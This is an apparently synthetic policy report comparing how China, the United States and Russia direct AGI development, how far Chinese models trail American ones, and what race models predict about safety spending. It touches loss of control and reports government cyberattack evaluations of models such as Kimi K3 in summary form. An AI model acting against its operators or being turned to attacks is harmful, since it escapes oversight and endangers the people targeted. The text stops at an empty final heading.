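# Safety investment and deliberate misuse in the state-led AGI programmes of rival countries

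## The two worries and the programmes they concern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some governments now support companies and laboratories that aim to build it, and some of these governments are rivals. Their programmes raise two worries. The first is that a government in a race may spend too little on keeping its systems safe. The second is that a government with a powerful system may deliberately use it against particular people or countries. These worries rest on different facts, so good evidence for one may be worthless as evidence for the other. They are easy to confuse because in both cases another country's AI causes the harm.

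Definitions of AGI vary. Eddie Wu, who heads the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. An early 2025 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, quoted him but used a stricter definition, under which a system would have to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. The Chinese phrase that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used in spring 2023 is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI or the more modest "general-purpose AI".

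General-purpose AI already exists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Nearly all the evidence on either worry concerns frontier models or weaker systems. Most leading American companies keep the trained parameters (the "weights") of their best models private and sell access, while most leading Chinese companies publish theirs, so that anyone can download, run and change these "open-weight" models.

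A state-led programme is AI development in which a government directs the goals, money, staff or computing power. The degree of state involvement varies. In March 2025, for example, Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, took investments from several state-led funds, while its competitor DeepSeek was funded by its parent company. Analysts disagree about whether China has a state AGI programme, so "programme" here covers both state laboratories and private work under state guidance.

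### Two claims that can be tested

The first worry is that a rival's state-led programme invests less in safety than others do, or less than the risk requires. Safety investment means money, staff, computing power and time spent on preventing accidents, misuse by outsiders and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Assessing whether a programme invests less than others involves comparing budgets, staff or months of testing, while assessing whether it invests enough requires a view of the risk, and every country might fall short at once. A country with weaker models might also invest less than its rivals and still invest enough.

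The second claim, selective use, is that the state controlling the system would use it against chosen people, groups or other states. Orders, purchases and recorded operations would support this claim. Cases where a government had the means but did not use them, or where courts stopped it, would count against the claim.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control falls under malfunctions. This report must further divide malicious use by who does it. It is a failure of safety investment when a badly guarded model helps a criminal, and selective use when a ministry uses the same model against its critics.

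The table shows how carefulness and intention combine.

| | The state's use is benign | The state's use is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | Little danger of either kind, though some risk of accidents remains | The system works reliably and does as its operators tell it, against the people they choose |
| **Careless developer** | Accidents, loss of control, or misuse by outsiders, none of which the state wanted | Selective use together with accidents, some of which may spoil the state's own operations |

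Engineering that made a system obey its operators perfectly would remove the danger of loss of control. It would also increase the danger of selective use, because a government that wants to watch or punish many people has so far needed many officials, some of whom are slow, corrupt or unwilling. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AI surveillance already allows control on a scale that no human bureaucracy could match.

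Safeguards, the technical measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, mostly restrain outsiders, so they help less against deliberate misuse by whoever controls the model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, explains that CAISI ran the best American models with their safeguards switched off to measure what they could do, although the public versions keep them on. Whoever controls a system can do the same for a customer of its choice. A developer could in principle reduce such misuse by training a model to refuse its own government too, but a state that directs a programme has an obvious reason not to fund that safety work.

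Remler makes much the same distinction. He writes that some risks come with any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards, but that the most significant ones come from the political system that builds and deploys it. He calls the Communist Party's direct use of AI "state instrumentalization". Part of his case rests on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The law establishes that the state could commandeer a company's model, but we need other evidence to judge whether it would, and against whom.

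The word "safety" can blur the two claims. Remler points out that a 2025 Chinese governance framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among AI safety risks. A company that pays staff to keep a chatbot off forbidden subjects may therefore count the cost as safety spending. That work doesn't protect against accidents or loss of control, as the definition above requires, and the company may have built a censorship tool.

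### Who the rivals are

Which countries count as "rivals" depends on whose point of view one takes. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, starts from that line. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, the rivals are the American models. The second worry also exists on both sides. According to Remler, Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI systems carry Western political values in their training data and could subtly influence the people who use them.

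The two claims therefore have to be examined for three countries. China is the main case because its public record is the richest. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable systems (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu), and British and American government bodies have tested several of their models. The United States has the leading models, built by private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. From the perspective of Beijing or Moscow, it is the rival whose intentions need explaining. The third country is Russia, but none of the capability comparisons below includes a figure for it. They compare Chinese models with American ones, or open models with closed ones.

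### How far apart the leading models are

The capability gap between the countries matters especially for the first claim. If Chinese models can do what American models could do six months ago, they pose roughly the risk that American developers faced then, and one should judge Chinese safety spending against that level of risk.

Half a year is about right. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast essay that 80,000 Hours published almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, gives the most recent overall figure. Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The longer record is similar. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that American ones have already reached. From 2023 until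 the end of 2025, where the table behind its comparison stops, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a second, smaller figure. Since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on the index. This comes close to a comparison of countries, because strong open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 are Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

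CAISI uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about three. CAISI used this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months.

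The gap has been somewhat narrower on cyberattack skills alone. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities and declines to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber skill that two American models made in April. By October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The difference between the two estimates may reflect that jump, or only a different set of tests.

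Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, trailed the strongest American models in a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. It was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choice, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the strongest models achieved on 20 flaws on average. Headlines have given a very different picture. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's release and six days before the assessment. It relied largely on the model beating the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which means writing the code for what users see on a screen.

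Percentages also mislead because a gap of a few points on a test that both models nearly master may hide a large difference on harder work. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence arrived at 3% from a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. China Daily repeated the 3% figure. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much larger the gap can be on harder work. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The second comparison is probably the better guide, because developers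 cannot have trained on unpublished questions.

China's lag may now be growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. The gap in computing power also suggests a growing lag, though estimates of that gap differ considerably. 80,000 Hours gives the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven.

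The gap matters much less for the second claim. Remler argues that one should ask what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail, and he seems to be right about selective use. A state does not need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages or break into a badly defended network. Kimi K3, which is well behind the frontier, completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if given access and told to do so.

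### What each kind of evidence can show

Plans and budgets are evidence of intention. The Politburo's phrase of 2023 showed that the subject had reached the top of the Party, but not whether anyone had built anything, or even which kind of AI the members had in mind. Qian complains that Americans discussing Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole field. Official promises about safety call for the same caution, since they are also statements of intention and are easy to make.

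Formal models of a race can show a developer's incentives, but not what a particular government has done. They use assumptions about what the winner gains and how much harm an accident would do to derive how much a self-interested developer would invest in safety, and the result is unreliable if those assumptions are wrong. Past secret programmes offer a partial check, because officials in them faced comparable pressures, though with other technologies.

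Counts of safety staff, spending and research come closest to measuring the first claim directly. But they cover only what organisations disclose, so a laboratory that did excellent safety work in secret would score zero.

Each test covers one product at one date. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautions that Z.ai's commercial service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Within about five weeks of GLM-5.2's release, testers had found Kimi K3 stronger at cyberattacks. Tests also reach only the models that developers publish or lend, so UK AISI and CAISI would never test a model that a security ministry kept to itself. A finding of weak safeguards supports the first claim but has little bearing on the second, since a state with hostile aims might guard its models very well against everyone else.

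Documented cases of misuse show that some official wanted it done and that people were willing to use the system to do it. Bengio and colleagues note, based on AI companies' security analyses, that state-associated groups use AI tools to assist in cyber operations. Companies can detect this only on services they run themselves, not when a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and a short list for a secretive country is weak evidence that misuse there is rare. All of the known cases involve systems weaker than AGI, and greater power could change what a government wants or fears. Still, a government that has already used a weaker tool against its critics has given some indication of what it would do with a stronger one.

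## How far governments direct AGI development

The worry about safety investment depends heavily on how far a government actually directs a programme. If company managers decide how long to test a model, a government's impatience matters only to the extent that it influences them. Deliberate misuse requires much less government direction, since a police ministry can buy or requisition a model it had no part in building.

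### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that AGI is central to Chinese strategy, drawing on eight years of official documents. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a development plan that listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research targets. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. Local governments then began to refer to AGI explicitly. Beijing's city government backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020 and published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced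 a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread AI through industry, science, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that AGI had by then become an explicit policy goal.

The national documents are weak evidence for this argument. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but holds that the speech "presupposed" AGI ambitions. He is also inconsistent about the 2017 plan, quoting the Chinese term for AGI from it but later writing that policy in those years did not use the term by name. His claim that the AI+ Initiative "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark is an interpretation of passages about software agents and large models. The initiative's numerical targets are for adoption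 of intelligent devices and agents, which are to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and a country could meet both targets with models well short of AGI. The local plans are better evidence because officials backed the term with money and institutions, but some look like ordinary industrial promotion. Anhui, for example, helped run a competition for more than 300 project teams and offered subsidies to winners who settled in the province.

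*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides more concrete evidence. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator". Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, is also BIGAI's founding director. He believes that genuine AGI requires embodiment, meaning that a system learns by acting in a real or closely simulated environment instead of from a fixed body of text. The simulator is meant to model a society of millions of people so that officials can test decisions on it, and it uses data about individuals, groups and public services to give early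 warning of trouble. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, a state funding body, included simulations of this kind in its guide for AGI research.

This shows that China has state-funded state laboratories whose declared aim is AGI. It does not show whether they are close to it or whether the central leadership has staked much on them. Hannas and colleagues rely largely on announcements by the institutes and the city, which have good reason to talk up their work. The computing power is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had reached 400 petaflops by September 2024. If that figure counts the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the 30 exaflops projected for the whole city in 2025 equal about 30,000. American companies were by then assembling single clusters of 100,000 chips. The simulator may matter more for selective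 use than for AGI, since the police could use a system that monitors the movement of a city's population even if it is not generally intelligent.

The opposing case starts with how the bureaucracy responded after the Politburo used the ambiguous phrase for AGI in 2023. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task and described such AI as still in its early stages. The "Skeptic" cites this article in a debate with a "Believer" that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025. The industry ministry then made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. Regulators also made Baidu wait for months in 2023 before it could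 open its chatbot to the public, which a government in a hurry would be unlikely to do. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic made the stronger case, especially on government policy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in a 2025 essay for The Wire China that China's leadership had not made AGI a national target. They saw no sign of a major investment in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they wrote, regarded current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI.

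Much of this argument rests on an absence of evidence. A secret project would also produce no announcements, although a government would struggle to hide the purchase and power supply of a hundred thousand chips. The Believer attributes China's lack of a cluster that size to American export controls on chips. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused centres, so it lacked conviction rather than chips. If the Believer is right, the lack of such a cluster is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

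The most authoritative document, the 15th Five-Year Plan, appeared after both sides had written. It sets national policy for 2026 to 2030 and calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026), an analysis by the research organisation Concordia AI, reports that this is the first time the term has appeared in a major national policy document since the Politburo used it in 2023. The plan supports Johnson's position, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke can no longer say that national planning ignores AGI. But if Concordia AI's analysis is right, the AI+ Initiative did not use the term, which weakens Johnson's account of 2025.

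The wording is cautious. "Exploring pathways" commits nobody to a date or a method, and the Chinese term is as ambiguous as before. The plan's other 30 mentions of AI concern two tasks. China is first to secure its own chips, computing centres, software and data, and then to use AI to raise productivity across the economy. The planners want general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop in parallel, and devote substantial space to robotics. Many phrases repeat the AI+ Initiative almost word for word. The plan also has general passages on managing AI's risks. When the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, presented the AI targets, he cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, similarly read Xi's position in July as being that AI is deeply important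 but should never become so all-consuming that officials lose sight of what really matters.

Johnson and the sceptics disagree partly over words. Johnson shows that Chinese governments pursue AGI, and the sceptics show that these governments are not racing for it. Both can be true of a state that funds several speculative routes to AGI but puts most of its effort into applications. There is no good public evidence of a single large AGI project.

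### What Beijing can make companies do

Companies rather than state laboratories build China's strongest models. Remler counted seven formidable developers, all of them companies, so how far the state directs development depends mainly on what officials can make them do.

Funding gives governments some influence over AGI development. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Chinese officials created an average of 238 government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, many in inland regions where private investors were scarce, and that the 2017 plan directed this existing system towards AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced support of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The sum covers chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as large models, and nobody has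 published the share that might reach AGI research. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to its own computing infrastructure, which is more than half the bank's figure per year, for a much narrower purpose. The state owns many computing centres, including Wuhan's, but its control of the computing power behind the best commercial models is mostly inferred from its control in other areas.

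Research grants reach universities more than frontier companies. NYU Shanghai's notice *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) describes China's national call for proposals, which opened in June. Each project may have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, and its leader must spend at least six months a year on it. These terms are familiar in academic research funding but poorly suited to building one giant model. The public notice gives no budget or topics, so any estimate of how much funding goes to AGI is guesswork.

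The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies, because its constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more members work, which includes every large developer. State bodies sometimes take a formal role too. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. Singer and Sheehan describe such seats as part of a wider crackdown between 2020 and 2022, when regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the share listing of its affiliate Ant Group. None of this shows a party committee deciding what a laboratory trains. There is also evidence that companies and scholars influence regulators. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted a rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies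 lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer.

Singer and Sheehan explain these swings by a general pattern in which Chinese leaders let companies grow when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. Writing in July 2025, when DeepSeek's success had restored the leadership's confidence but the economy was still poor, Singer and Sheehan declined to predict which factor would prevail. Since then, officials have tightened control over technology and people leaving the country.

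### Controls on exports and travel

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items. The bans would cover tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure or government systems, models trained on what China classes as "core data", high-performance agents for military and other highly sensitive settings, and certain systems for detecting deepfakes.

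The important item for frontier models is a licence requirement. It would apply to the weights, source code and architecture of any model that meets one of three criteria: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some recognised measure. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the closest was at about a fifth of it. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. The ranking criterion could cover many more, since the ministries name no ranking body and a high place on a narrow measure might be enough.

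The controls have wide exceptions. They do not cover technology that is already public, for instance as open weights, or access through an application programming interface (API), in which the customer sends queries and the model stays on the provider's computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, though according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a company that uses its own foreign data centre might receive an automatic licence. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, asks whether automatic licences will amount to extra paperwork or to a new means of controlling open-source AI. The answer depends on detailed rules that the ministries have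 yet to issue.

Comments on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. The registration requirement, however, is already in force. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of any listed technology, including transfers already under way. They must also register when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk believes officials had in mind the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The American company Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review forced the two companies to undo the deal. Under the draft catalogue, such a sale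 would need an export licence.

The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent attacks on critical systems and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The same licence can serve both purposes, so it is unclear from the rules which one matters more to the officials who will grant it.

Ding and Anderson's November Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, found that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. This suggests that Beijing can steer developers merely by proposing a ban, but the causal link is uncertain. Z.ai had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model before releasing it in August, two months before the proposal, and American companies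 were also restricting their most cyber-capable models. Alibaba may simply want to charge for its best product.

The evidence on China's travel restrictions comes from anonymous reports and a published regulation, which do not match. In May 2026 Bloomberg's sources said that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carried the report, noted that the number of people affected was unknown. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

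The regulation, State Council Decree 841, is narrower. According to the English summary in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), it includes exit restrictions for people who break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. In the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the commerce ministry and other central departments make the decision. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials may stop someone from leaving only after a violation, not solely because of their job or employer. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the approval system has another basis, perhaps unpublished instructions of the kind long used for nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Separate rules on outbound investment, in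 force since 1 July, limit companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

Beijing's best-documented powers over private developers therefore let it block sales, releases and perhaps foreign travel. Its power to tell them what to build is harder to demonstrate. On safety, this means officials could block a dangerous release, and would share responsibility for it if they chose not to. On selective use, an executive who needs permission to take his children abroad would find it hard to refuse a ministry's request. This is an inference about officials' leverage, because the reports give fear of technology leaks as the reason for requiring permission.

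### The United States

American officials have talked about a national AGI project more openly than Chinese ones. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its recommendations. Congress took a much smaller step in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

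The Genesis Mission comes closer to a state programme. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to train models and agents on it for research in fields such as energy and materials. Its stated aim is faster scientific discovery. The department soon signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, and the companies still build their frontier models for themselves.

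In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House regards the most advanced AI as a matter of national security, but it does not establish that the force will build a model or direct the companies that do.

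The US government invests far less in AI than private investors do. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By then, Microsoft alone had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House, was to spend $100 billion a year, mostly from private investors. The government sometimes takes stakes in companies, and in August 2025 it acquired almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It has no equivalent of party organisations inside companies, and its leverage comes from contracts and regulation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models shows that a developer can resist the government but faces consequences for doing so.

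Washington's most forceful tool has been export controls, mostly on chips. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that appears in China's draft, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. American law does not require private AI researchers to seek approval before travelling, although people with security clearances must report foreign trips.

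American developers also influence the government. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe them invoking a Chinese AGI threat to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and relief from state regulation. But an analyst in Beijing who applied Johnson's method to American documents would find a congressional commission demanding AGI, a president invoking the Manhattan Project and an intelligence chief in charge of superintelligence. The analyst could easily conclude that the United States has a state AGI programme, making the same leap from official language to actual control.

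### Russia

Russia has the closest tie between the state and a leading developer, but has achieved the least at the frontier. President Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The 2019 text mentions "universal (strong)" AI, roughly what others call AGI, and describes creating it as a complex scientific problem for basic research. Its practical goals concern adoption, skills, computing power and independence from foreign technology. As in China, AGI is part of the plan but not its main focus.

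Sber, the country's largest bank, took a leading part in drafting the strategy and is one of the main organisations carrying it out. The state owns half of Sber's shares plus one. The bank runs its own supercomputers and develops GigaChat, one of the two best-known Russian families of language models; the other comes from Yandex, a private company. The government also funds AI research centres at universities. In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on AI and said that Russia needed its own models.

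State ownership lets the Kremlin influence Sber's decisions more directly than Beijing can influence DeepSeek's. It is unknown whether the Kremlin uses this influence to set research priorities or safety budgets, because the public record consists mostly of strategies, speeches and corporate announcements. Western sanctions limit Russia's supply of advanced chips. Russian law restricts travel by people with access to state secrets, which could cover some AI staff, but these restrictions long predate current AI systems.

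The table places the three countries on each lever.

| Lever | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan | Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths to AGI, with no date; most targets concern adoption | Commission called for an AGI project in 2024; Genesis Mission aims at scientific discovery | Strategy of 2019, revised in 2024, treats strong AI as a basic research problem |
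| State laboratories | Several pursue AGI by name; companies build the strongest models | National laboratories supply computing and data for science; companies build the frontier models | State-controlled Sber develops a leading domestic model |
| State funds and computing centres | Large and dispersed; share going to AGI unknown | Small beside private spending; stake in Intel | Sber's own supercomputers; sanctions limit chips |
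| Research grants | National programme for multi-institution projects; AGI share unknown | Federal science funding, with no single AGI programme | University AI centres |
| Presence in firms | Party organisations and some board seats; influence on research inferred | No party presence; leverage through contracts and regulation | Majority ownership of Sber; influence on research inferred |
| Export controls on AI | Registration binding since October 2026; bans and licences still in draft | Strict on chips; rule on model weights withdrawn in May 2025 | No prominent rule specific to AI models |
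| Limits on staff travel | Approval system reported by anonymous sources; published decree requires a violation | No approval for private staff; clearance holders report trips | General limits for people with access to state secrets |

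## What race models and past secret programmes lead one to expect

Very little is public about how officials or company managers in any of the rival countries trade speed against caution when they build AI, so researchers have approached the question indirectly. Some have modelled mathematically what a self-interested competitor would do in a race. Others have studied what governments did when they built nuclear and biological weapons in secret, often with a poor idea of their rivals' progress.

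### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems are never used.

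A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team suffers when the other side succeeds. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If it goes just below that level, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower expects s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

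s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can't set its safety above Δ/e, and it has no reason to set it lower, since that would add risk without making victory more certain. Its safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but describe the follower's choice in words and omit the algebra. The results below are for a lead of Δ = 0.3.

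| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose s = 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by waiting. At s = 0.6, the follower gets 0.3 either way, so it has nothing to gain.

Δ measures a lead in units of the performance that a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety delays a team by a year, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5, and a leader facing the greatest enmity can go only halfway to complete safety without risking its lead. If complete safety takes three months, the same lead is a Δ of 2, and the leader can adopt complete safety. The half-year lag of Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to anyone's safety without an estimate of how much time adequate precautions take.

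The formula does not include regime type, so a democracy and a dictatorship with the same lead over the same rival would take the same precautions. Under the model, safety is low in any close and hostile race, whichever side is ahead. Someone who thinks autocracies are less safe has to argue that autocracy changes one of the quantities in the model, such as enmity or the harm from a disaster.

The follower's fear of a disaster makes the leader safer. If a disaster is worth −d to the follower instead of 0, the same algebra gives a limit of Δ(1 + d)/e on the leader's safety. With a lead of 0.3, e = 1 and d = 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The leader's own fear of disaster has no effect, because it is already choosing the highest safety level at which it still wins. The enmity in the formula, e, is also the follower's. If China is the closest follower, the safety of American developers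 in this model depends on how much Beijing would hate to see them succeed and how much it fears an accident.

But the closest follower may not be Chinese. Δ is the gap between the two best teams, wherever they are. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and 2025 was American, so an American leader's closest rival was probably another American company. More competitors also make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result in its literature review, from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

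Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and to 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind takes less care over safety, whereas a team that knows only its own capability does so mainly when that capability is low.

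### Laggards, luck and safety know-how

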